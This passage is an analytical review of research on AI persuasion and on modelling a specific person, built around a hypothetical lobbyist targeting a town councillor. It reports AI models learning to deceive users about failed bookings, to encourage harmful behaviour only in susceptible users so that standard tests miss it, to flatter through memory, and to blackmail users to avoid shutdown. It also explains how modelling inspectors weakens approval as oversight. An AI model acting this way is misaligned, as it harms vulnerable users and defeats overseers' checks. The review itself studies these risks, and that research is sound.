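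Gao and colleagues showed mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the scoring model on new human judgments during the search reduces the damage from searching too hard, but not the loss from ordinary random errors. By analogy, the company could learn from Pruitt's real replies that her model responds well to Victorian mayors when she doesn't. Her replies would help less with the many small errors that make a mediocre argument look slightly better than a good one.

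Getting real replies from Pruitt also brings back the risk that rehearsal was supposed to remove, because she sees every attempt. A lobbyist without a model can watch her face too, so the more a conversation depends on reacting to what she says, the smaller the advantage from having practised beforehand.

A model might help more with timing. The same remark about closed shops could move Pruitt on the anniversary of her father's closing sale and irritate her during a budget meeting. If the lobbyist can combine 100 messages with ten moments, he has 1,000 options, and the expected maximum rises from 2.51 to 3.24. He gets the full benefit only if the combinations really differ and the model predicts the effect of timing as accurately as the effect of wording. Old posts have dates but reveal little about how someone feels this afternoon. Han and colleagues suggest that data from phones and wearable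 sensors could help choose the right message for a smoker at a particular moment. A manipulator with the same data could find the moment when someone is least able to resist.

### If Pruitt finds out

McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that rehearsal is more powerful when the target doesn't know about the model. If Pruitt learned about it, she could ask the company to put its case in writing, bring a colleague to the meeting, or refuse to decide on the day. The model would also become less accurate, because it learned from posts she wrote before she suspected anything. The company could try to simulate her being suspicious, but it would have few examples of how she behaves when she is.

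Awareness is only a partial defence. Pruitt may recognize a guilt trip and still feel guilty. She may also start to distrust people who have done nothing wrong, such as an old customer who just wants to talk about her father. In chess, both players can prepare with models of each other, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues find less worrying than one-sided access. But a town councillor is unlikely to commission a model of every lobbyist she meets, so access would probably be one-sided.

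### Reasons and weaknesses

The formula does not distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation, because T measures only how far a message moves Pruitt towards a yes. Rehearsal might show that she is worried about lorries passing the primary school. The lobbyist could then propose a different route, which would give her a reason to agree and might get the town a better scheme. The same rehearsal might show that she gives way when somebody hints that her father would have been ashamed of her, and a message containing that hint would also score well.

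McIlroy-Young and colleagues see the same ambiguity in job interviews. Both sides can benefit if the applicant learns which parts of her experience matter to the interviewer. The interviewer is worse off if she has learned how to "push their buttons" to make up for a lack of merit. The part of a message's effect that is specific to Pruitt depends on both what she cares about and where she is vulnerable, so a model that gets better at predicting that part will tend to reveal more of both.

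A search for persuasive messages can also lead to less honest ones, even if nobody intends it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The lobbyist could restrict his search to messages that are true and give Pruitt a real reason. Suppose 20 of his 100 drafts meet this standard and work as well on average as the others. If he searches all 100, the winning draft will be honest only a fifth of the time. If he searches only the honest 20, the expected maximum falls from 2.51 to 1.87. He would give up about a quarter of the gain, and Pruitt couldn't tell from a single conversation whether the lobbyist had done so.

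## Does it work on real people?

A decisive experiment would compare three ways of choosing a message. Researchers would recruit a few thousand volunteers, build a model of each one from interviews or old posts, and write a hundred messages on a question the volunteers hadn't discussed. One group would receive the message that scored highest when tested on their own model. A second group would receive the message that works best on people in general. A third would receive the message that scored highest on a model of someone else with the same age, sex and politics. The researchers would then measure how far each volunteer's opinion moved, and ideally what the volunteer did about it a month later.

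Using a model of a different person keeps everything else the same, including the number of drafts, so any difference must come from whose data the model contains. The property company could judge from the result whether modelling Joan Pruitt is worth the effort.

| Result | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Messages chosen on the person's own model work best | Model Pruitt |
| Messages chosen on either model beat the general message by the same amount | Model any similar councillor |
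| The general message does as well as one chosen on the person's own model | Save the money |
| The general message does better than both | Stop rehearsing, because the models mislead |

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. Even simpler tests of personalization were rare until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization. The experiment is feasible, though. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated versions of the participants talked to the same four chatbots as the participants did, then ranked the chatbots. That study was about which chatbot people prefer, but researchers could use a similar setup to test persuasion.

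### Predicting what smokers will like

The closest study on the modelling side is by Han and colleagues, published in February 2026. Its digital twins used each young smoker's ratings of seven messages to predict their ratings of three others. All the participants were trying to quit or meant to start trying within a month. Half of the messages each person saw suggested distractions from a craving, and the other half suggested accepting the craving without judging it. Participants rated the quality of each message's content, how much it would help them cope with an urge, and how much it would help them quit.

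The best twins gave exactly the right score 45% to 49% of the time. On average, that was 12 percentage points better than language models that didn't have the person's earlier ratings. When Han and colleagues merged the five possible scores into positive, neutral and negative, the best twins were right 66% to 75% of the time.

But the twins may have learned only how each smoker uses a rating scale. If every smoker gave a favourite score half of the time, a program that always predicted that score would be right about half of the time, as often as the best twins. It would still be useless for choosing a message, because it would predict the same score for every message.

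Han and colleagues acknowledge that people use rating scales differently, but they didn't compare the twins with a program like that. They also report agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. The best twins reached about 0.3, but a model can get agreement beyond chance by learning a person's scoring habits. A better test would subtract each smoker's average from their ratings, then check whether the twin can still predict which of the three remaining messages the smoker liked most.

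There is some reason to doubt that these models work well on real people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* includes a study in which people and their digital twins (AI models of them) judged how badly various online advertising practices violated privacy. The twins' average ranking of the practices was close to the people's, with a correlation of 0.88. But for any one practice, a person's judgment was almost unrelated to their own twin's. An operator could use such a model to learn what bothers people in general, but not what bothers a particular person more than it bothers others.

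A small trial of messages encouraging exercise had a similar result. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), 54 people rated 941 messages from 1 to 5. Messages personalized by a language model averaged between 3.79 and 3.89, against 2.62 to 2.76 for messages without personalization. Personalization may not explain the gap, because the language model may simply have written better messages. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) describes a trial whose conditions have the same names, in which one kind of message without personalization was a fixed template written by psychologists.

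The same description distinguishes a language model that received the person's earlier messages and ratings from one that started afresh each time. In the 2025 results, both averaged between 3.79 and 3.89. If the conditions worked the same way in both trials, giving the model a person's earlier reactions raised the average by at most a tenth of a point.

Ratings also may not predict behaviour reliably, although Han and colleagues cite a review that links smokers' ratings of messages to later changes in beliefs, intentions and smoking. Their own study did not use twins to choose which messages people received, so it could not measure the effect of doing so. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots asked people to give to charity. Changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change their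 decisions about donating.

Simulated people also seem too easy to convince. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites one study in which simulated readers reacted too strongly to rewritten headlines, and another in which simulated customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who didn't buy. A lobbyist who practised on a model of Pruitt that raised only half her objections would be underprepared to meet her.

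### Telling an AI system who it is talking to

Most experiments on real people test personalized messages without first trying them on a model of the person. They are still relevant, because if information about people doesn't make messages more persuasive, a model built from the same information can't help much.

The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people had short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of increasing the participant's agreement were 81.2% higher than a human opponent's, which means it was the more persuasive of the two in 64.4% of the cases where they differed.

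That comparison combines the effect of being GPT-4 with the effect of having the facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect. The odds were 48.7% higher with them, which Salvi and colleagues first reported as statistically significant. In September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. According to the *Author Correction*, the difference is not significant, and the plausible range runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. Converted in the same way as the 64.4%, these odds mean that GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 69%. So the experiment is compatible both with a large benefit from personal data and with none.

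Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit from personalizing messages in a much larger sample of 8,587 people. GPT-4 wrote political messages for some readers using demographic and political facts they had just supplied. These messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 points for messages written without the facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts, or different ones, didn't help. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

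The largest experiment, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, had 76,977 British participants and covered 707 political issues. It is large enough to compare personalization with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. Without personal information, the chatbots moved people's agreement by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much various changes added to that.

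| Change to the chatbot | Additional change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Giving it information about the person | 0.43 points |
| Picking the best of 12 to 20 possible replies (commercial models) | 0.63 points |
| Training it with ten times as much computation | 1.59 points |
| Telling it to focus on facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Picking the best of 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.32 points |
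| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 points |

The gain from personal information is small but probably real, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested three ways of providing the information, and none added more than 1 point.

One of the three comes closer to rehearsal than any other published experiment on real people. A scoring model picked the chatbot's replies, and in a random half of conversations it also received the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and nine other facts, such as age, political party and trust in AI. This barely made the replies more persuasive. However, the scoring model didn't simulate the person, and it had only that short description to work from.

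Other studies found more evidence that personalization works. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT tailor advertisements and political appeals to people's personality, politics or moral values. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, messages tailored to the recipient were more persuasive than messages that weren't. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a similar effect for political advertisements matched to people's personalities.

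That advantage can survive a warning. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which a pop-up told readers that an advertisement targeted their personality. The targeted advertisements still worked better. This supports the suspicion that finding out about the company's model wouldn't be enough to protect Pruitt.

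### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalization on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Over several months, they used AI-run accounts to post more than a thousand comments on the Reddit forum Change My View. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. Some accounts had posed as invented people, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim.

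For some comments, a separate language model first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The AI system then wrote a reply for a person of that description. Users on the forum award a mark to anyone who changes their view, and the researchers used this mark to measure success. According to a draft of their results, personalized comments earned the mark 18% of the time, generic AI comments 17%, and comments from a model fine-tuned on previously successful forum comments 9%. Ordinary users earned it about 3% of the time.

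After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish the study, so it never went through peer review. The draft also doesn't show that the AI system argued well, since comments from an invented rape victim may persuade people for reasons unrelated to the argument. Still, the difference between personalized and generic comments was as small as in the *Science* experiment, and could easily be due to chance.

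This experiment came unusually close to what the property company wants to do, because it used information from the target's own posts without the target's consent. But the researchers reduced each posting history to a few facts, discarding most of what might have been specific to the person. Pruitt's posts would have become something like "woman, fifties, moderate, small town", with no mention of her father's shop.

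### Why the results differ

Studies that find personalization helps tend to measure how persuasive people think a message is, while most of those that find little benefit measure whether opinions changed. People may like a message that seems written for them without changing their minds.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares a personalized AI system with a human, so it includes everything else that GPT-4 does better than an average debater. The *Science* experiment compares an AI system with and without personal information. Even a chatbot that starts without this information picks some up during the conversation. After two or three replies, it can have learned why someone opposes a policy, and knowing their age and party in advance may add little. The lobbyist can likewise learn a good deal about Pruitt by asking her what she thinks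 of the mill.

Chance is another likely reason. Suppose that, among people who started with the same opinion, opinions after a conversation have a standard deviation of about 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point benefit from personalization, an experiment needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups. To detect a benefit of 0.43 points, it needs about 34,000 in each. Salvi and colleagues divided 900 people among 12 conditions. An experiment of that size will usually fail to detect a small benefit, and when it does detect one, the estimate will tend to be too large.

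Hackenburg and Margetts suggest two explanations for their result. The most persuasive case for a policy may depend on the policy rather than the reader, which would leave personalization little to add. Or GPT-4 may have been inaccurate about what particular groups believe and so tailored its messages badly, in which case a better model could do better. In their response to critics, *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they say they had expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalization, and that their result might be a lower bound on what AI systems can do.

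These experiments tested whether it helps to know basic facts about a person, such as that Pruitt is a woman in her fifties with moderate views, which any visitor to a council meeting could guess. None of them gave an AI system anything like ten years of someone's posts. The results are good evidence that basic facts add little, but weak evidence about what the company could do with four thousand posts. Even that many posts might not help much. Digital twins built from hundreds of survey answers had far more information than a demographic profile, but it did little to improve their predictions in new studies.

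### Messages meant for somebody else

The experiment that comes closest to swapping in another person's model is in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* by Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026). They divided people into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity, and had humans and GPT-4.5 write short charity appeals for each group. Every participant read two appeals written for their own group, two generic ones and two written for somebody very different. For example, an older, conservative, religious man might see an appeal written for a young, left-wing woman with no religion. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

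In the first study, with 658 people, personalized appeals raised no more money than generic ones, but more than appeals meant for somebody else. In the second, with 642 people, personalized appeals raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for those meant for somebody else. The difference was about a quarter of a cent. The AI-written appeals were the same in both studies, so the change may have come from chance or from the human writers, who wrote for people like themselves in the second study.

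In the second study, participants rated the generic AI-written appeals 4.94 out of 7, the personalized ones 4.93, and those meant for somebody else 4.55. So personalized appeals did no better than generic ones, and did worse when they were aimed at the wrong person. A researcher who compared only the two kinds of personalized appeal would conclude that personalization works, although a charity could do just as well by sending everybody the generic appeal.

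A bad model of Pruitt could therefore be worse for the property company than no model. If it was built partly from a stranger's posts, the lobbyist might open with a subject that means nothing to her. But the experiment probably exaggerates this risk, because the wrong recipients were nearly opposites of the right ones. Messages chosen for a similar councillor would probably fail less often, and a decisive experiment would test them.

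### Beating experts without a profile

AI systems have become very persuasive without knowing much about the people they talk to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted in June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

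In conversations about giving to Save the Children, an AI system also raised about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than human canvassers did. The canvassers had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The sum is small, but the result shows that the AI's advantage isn't limited to opinions on a questionnaire.

Little of this seems to have come from knowledge of the individual. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say they instructed the AI systems to provide information, and they mention no personal profiles. The systems apparently had only what each person typed during a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

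The advantage came mostly from volume. An AI system made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, listening or the other person's values in a conversation did no better than those who had relied on facts.

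One possible explanation is that a person who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one that matters to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention this but can't separate it from other explanations. If it is right, a chatbot that makes 37 claims has less need to know beforehand which one will matter. Someone who meets the target over coffee can't recite 37 facts about a mill, so he would have more reason to find the right one in advance, though nobody has tested this.

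The same study also tested whether practice helps. After losing to the AI systems, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI system, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI system would have said at any point. When they tried again on the same topics, their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5. This shows that a skilled person can practise for hours with good feedback and hardly improve. It doesn't show what rehearsing on a target would achieve, because the debaters practised against a better persuader, not on models of the people they would meet.

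Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This fading matters a lot to a political party that wants to win people over permanently, but not to the property company, which only needs Pruitt to agree until the vote.

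### Fraud, long contact and the most susceptible people

A small average gain can come from a large effect on a few people. If personalization moved one person in a hundred by 43 points and nobody else, the average gain would be 0.43 points, the same as in the *Science* experiment. There is no evidence that the gain was distributed like this. But a fraudster who writes to a million people can make a lot of money if one in a hundred is susceptible, even if everyone else deletes the message. The property company has to persuade Pruitt and can't switch to a more susceptible councillor.

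The experiments are also better evidence about persuasion than about manipulation. Most gave people arguments about public policy or asked them for a small donation, and the participants had usually agreed to take part. Ethics committees would not normally let researchers search for a volunteer's worst memory and use it to get money out of her. Personal information might add little to an argument about taxes but a great deal to a lie about someone's son being in hospital, because the liar needs to know that she has a son.

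Experiments on phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password, come closer to fraud. In a study with 101 participants, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested emails that an AI system had personalized with public information about each recipient. Among those who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

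That is a much bigger difference than any in the political experiments, and it is a difference in what people did. But the ordinary emails differed from the personalized ones in quality as well as in personal detail, so the experiment doesn't show how much the detail contributed. The personalized emails also used only facts about the recipients, such as their work and interests, and weren't rehearsed on a simulation of how they would react. For many frauds the facts may be enough, since the fraudster needs only a plausible reason for writing and can move on if the target doesn't answer.

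Relationships are harder to study. Participants in these experiments talked with strangers, usually for about 15 minutes, and could leave. In a romance scam, the fraudster may write to someone every day for months before asking for money. Each reply reveals more about the target, and the fraudster learns from real reactions instead of simulated ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and list the effect of repeated conversations with AI systems as an open question.

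A model of a specific person could be much more useful in a long relationship with that person than in a short debate, because the operator has time to correct the model's mistakes and a reason to choose the right day to act. It could also be unnecessary, since a target who trusts the operator may tell him what would persuade her.

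## Could an AI system do this without being asked?

An AI system could also be the operator. Suppose Joan Pruitt spends every evening for a month discussing the mill vote with a chat assistant. Nobody at the company that runs the assistant cares how she votes. But the assistant receives more candid information about her than the lobbyist ever will, it chooses what to say to her, and its developers may have trained it to give replies that people like. It could end up manipulating her without being told to.

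### The case against modelling people

In 2019, AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that developers should be cautious about highly capable AI systems that model people at all. Their argument was about people in general, but it applies equally to a model of one person.

What people approve of with limited time and information can differ from what they want on reflection. Developers can check an AI system's work only by asking whether people approve of it. In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, a system designs a transit network for a city, and people inspect its proposals. If the system has learned only about streets and buses, it can make a bad design look good only by luck. If it has also learned how its inspectors judge designs, its proposals will suit the inspectors' judgment as well as the streets, so approval becomes weaker evidence that a design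 is good.

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the designs are good, and the inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good. If the system uses a model of the inspectors to get 80% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 53%, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They admit that leaving people out of the system doesn't fully solve the problem. If inspectors keep rejecting designs and having the system rebuilt until one passes, they are also selecting for designs that fool them. But this selection happens only once per rebuild, so the pressure is weaker.

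Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that developers often build something slightly different from what they intended, so systems similar to the intended design need to be safe too. They warn that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning the range of possible systems, arranged so that similar ones are near each other. For example, Pruitt's assistant might draft ten replies, predict her reaction to each, and send the one she would understand best. If a developer changed the rule so that it sent the reply most likely to bring her back the next day, the predictions would stay the same, but the assistant would be testing replies on a model of her for somebody else's benefit.

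A commenter on the essay objected to this idea of closeness, using the example of a data scientist in a police department who trains a simple program to predict which crimes will never be solved, so that detectives can spend their time on the others. The commenter argued that it would be silly to stop the project because the program is too close to one that tries to commit the perfect crime.

The police program doesn't choose or do anything, which is a good reason not to worry about every program that predicts behaviour. But a burglar could use it to pick a target, and a chat assistant, unlike the police program, already chooses words and sends them to the person they might influence.

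Garrabrant later explained closeness differently in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). His main concern was now that someone inspecting a system's internal workings would struggle to tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating them, rather than that the system might slip from one into the other. He thought that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a very capable system's reasoning about physics from its reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. In Pruitt's case, an inspector might discover that the assistant had predicted which sentence would upset her, but a tactful assistant would need that prediction too.

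Shah agreed that the distinction is hard to draw but was more optimistic about drawing it. He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether its training feedback comes from people or a program. A system that works on physics needs to learn far less about people than one that works in sales. By that standard, an assistant that helps Pruitt with her decisions has to model her to some extent, however its developers train it.

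He also pointed out that avoiding human models would mean giving up a safeguard. If people supervise how a system reasons, and not just its results, the system will learn about people from their supervision. Shah doubted that developers could succeed with very little human modelling, so he wanted more work on supervision. Garrabrant thought both risks deserved attention and that researchers were neglecting ways to avoid human models.

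Kumar and Garrabrant had themselves listed reasons why avoidance is difficult. It isn't obvious how a system with no information about what people want could do much good. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. Written goals usually leave out something people care about, so developers prefer systems that can work out what they meant. And imitating human thinking may be the best way to perform some tasks.

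Developers of chat assistants took the other path by training them on human writing, so whether Pruitt's assistant should learn about people is largely settled. The important questions now are how much it infers about her and what its training leads it to do with that information.

### What a chat model infers about its user

Early evidence came from probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a fact from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from synthetic conversations.

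A probe's accuracy isn't good evidence on its own that the model has worked out who the user is, because the input text alone may be enough to make the same prediction. For example, if someone asks for help with spelling homework, a program that only counts words could guess that the user is a child. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) revisited four well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and compared their results with what the input text alone would predict. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

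A more convincing test is to change the supposed user model and see whether the system behaves differently. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as income, political orientation and emotional state. They trained a procedure to compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers and insert these into a copy that hadn't seen the conversation, until the copy gave similar answers.

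Editing those numbers changed the model's guesses about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits aimed at one attribute, such as gender, flipped 78% of the multiple-choice answers about it, while random changes of the same size flipped 13%. The targeted edits were imprecise, because they also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes. When Holmov and colleagues made the model treat a user as well-meaning instead of hostile, its refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%.

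These models seem to have a crude working picture of the user. Only about 20% of it varied from user to user. The rest described a default user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, calm and well-meaning, though the models' confidence was high only for "well-meaning". Much of such a model's picture of Pruitt would therefore describe this default user rather than him. Larger models may do better, and the method couldn't have found a more detailed picture because it looked only for the 13 attributes that the researchers had chosen.

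A user's writing style may matter more than the name they sign with. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes identified gender-associated features of writing style almost perfectly, with peak scores above 0.975 where guessing would give 0.5. They detected the gender of the sign-off name less reliably, with a peak of 0.717. The models' answers changed with the writing style but not with the name, as would be expected if the models were responding to a type of person.

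Models can sometimes recognize an individual. Some coding tools include the user's email address in the model's input, and models can identify some authors from their writing style. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that when the user seems to be a well-known AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and express less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects vary by model and researcher.

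An AI system may recognize someone and behave differently as a result without being able to predict what that person will do. Emulating Pruitt would require individuation, which none of these studies measured.

### Manipulation that nobody ordered

A system can learn to manipulate people even if its developers only want it to please its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from users. Other language models simulated the users and their ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chat model on its best- and worst-rated ones, then had it talk to more users.

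The chat model's original safety training had left it mostly well behaved, but within a few rounds it learned to do whatever earned good ratings. Users tended to rate it badly when it admitted that the tool for booking their flight had failed, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking. In conversations resembling therapy, some users wanted to return to drugs or violence and rewarded the model for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them.

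Most real users would presumably object to such advice, so Williams and colleagues had only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give appropriate advice to nearly everybody else. It could identify them from background information, such as a hint that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The result also held when the background didn't say that these users were gullible.

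Harm to so few people is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who posed as 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible ones. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as it had before training.

Two attempted remedies had disappointing results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, the chat model stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted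 to go to New York in such weather.

The training closely resembled rehearsal, because the system tried many approaches on simulated people without risk, and the procedure reinforced the approaches that worked. None of the simulated people was a model of a named individual, and the system didn't need one because it only had to recognize the kind of user who would reward bad advice.

The experiment shows what can happen if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users would do so. Williams and colleagues didn't test real people. They chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they called one of their setups unrealistic. Their models were small and are now old. When they tried training over longer conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

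### Flattery with a memory

Flattery is a milder version of the same problem. AI researchers call it sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. A system with long-term memory can flatter someone about things she said months ago. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) treats this as distinct from agreeing with what a user has just said, and tests whether a system relies on a stored opinion when the task calls for facts or more recent information.

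Memory seems to make flattery much worse. In *PersistBench* (2026), most models with stored memories endorsed users' beliefs almost every time they should have resisted, and the average failure rate on financial questions was 99%. Turning the memories off substantially reduced the failures. These results come from test questions, so they don't show how often this happens in everyday use.

Having more information about the user doesn't fully explain this. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found that they flattered users more than when they read the earlier conversations directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from those conversations, possibly because it removes the user's doubts. Pruitt might write that the mill scheme is probably a racket, but that she would like to see the traffic figures. If the system stores only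 that she thinks the scheme is a racket, it may agree with her in June about something she was unsure of in March.

Flattery can be manipulation when it exploits someone's pleasure in being agreed with. But it would push Pruitt towards what she already believes, so it would help the property company only if she already favoured the scheme. Flattering her also doesn't require a model that predicts her, because remembering one of her opinions is enough.

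### What developers test

Several AI developers now mention manipulation in the documents they publish about their models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. A comparison group instead read cards that also favoured one side.

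Some versions of the model were told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others had the same kind of goal but were not told to use these tactics, and were told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, at least one of eight manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the versions told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the others.

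The 8.8% is more relevant here because nobody had asked the model for those tactics, though somebody had still given it a side to argue for. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, so the study doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant would manipulate someone like Pruitt.

More manipulative tactics didn't reliably make the model more successful. On policy, the versions with and without manipulative instructions both generally influenced people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On health, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the version without them. The version without them was less effective than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had.

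Akbulut and colleagues also generated artificial conversations on policy. The model used manipulative tactics more often in these than it did with real people, which they think is probably because simulated participants behave differently. This is another reason to be cautious about results from simulated users, including those of Williams and colleagues.

### Does it take an emulation?

There is evidence that chat systems form rough models of their users, and that training can lead them to exploit those models without anyone asking them to. The evidence doesn't show that they form emulations of their users.

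For much of the potential harm, this difference hardly matters. If an assistant had ten million users and 2% of them were susceptible, it could harm 200,000 people by telling them apart from the rest. Blackmail, which is coercion rather than manipulation, doesn't require an emulation either. It requires one damaging fact and a guess that the person wants to keep it secret. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experimental scenarios in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down.

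An emulation would be more useful if the system needed to influence one particular person who wasn't especially susceptible. Pruitt is an example, because only she can cast her vote. In experiments, giving chatbots basic facts about people has made them little more persuasive, so a rough model would probably give an assistant little extra power over her.

Some designs for more personal assistants go further. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a system that keeps an estimate of the user's current state of mind, written s_t. One part of it predicts how that state will change after the system acts:

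p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Here s_{t−1} is the user's previous state and a_{t−1} is what the system did then. Another part predicts what a user in a given state will say. Together, the two parts could simulate Pruitt's response to a reply before the assistant sent it. The design is meant to improve personalization, but it is the kind Kumar and Garrabrant worried about, because a developer could turn it into a tool for manipulation by changing how it chooses among replies.

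An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks on its own, could also build a shadow twin as one step of a larger job. If the property company told an agent to get the mill rezoned, the agent might find Pruitt's four thousand posts and have a language model answer as her, even though the company never asked for a model of her. None of the experiments described here shows an agent doing this, and its model of Pruitt would start with the same weaknesses as the lobbyist's. But if the agent could also talk to her every evening, it could use her real replies to correct the model's mistakes.

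## Which design choices make the risk larger or smaller?

The property company, or an AI agent working for it, can get a likeness of Joan Pruitt from a model's pretraining, by putting information about her in the prompt, by retrieving her old posts, or by fine-tuning a model on them. Developers and the companies that sell access to models can make each of these easier or harder. But researchers have tested many of the possible protections for other purposes, such as keeping emails private or keeping models ignorant of biological weapons, so those results apply to her case only by analogy.

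### Training data

A developer who collects text for pretraining decides how much to record about who wrote it. If the developer includes Pruitt's four thousand posts as one long file under her name, the model can learn to associate her name with her voice and opinions. The model still learns from the posts if the developer scatters them and deletes the names, but an operator who asks for an answer in Pruitt's name will get one that resembles her less.

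Deleting names doesn't make the data anonymous. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour can reveal whose anonymized records it was built from, and chess models identify players from their moves alone. Language models can also match pseudonymous writing to its author, so someone might use them to link many of a person's scattered posts. Deleting names also makes a model less useful, because a resident can't use it to find out which councillors voted for a bypass if it has never seen their names.

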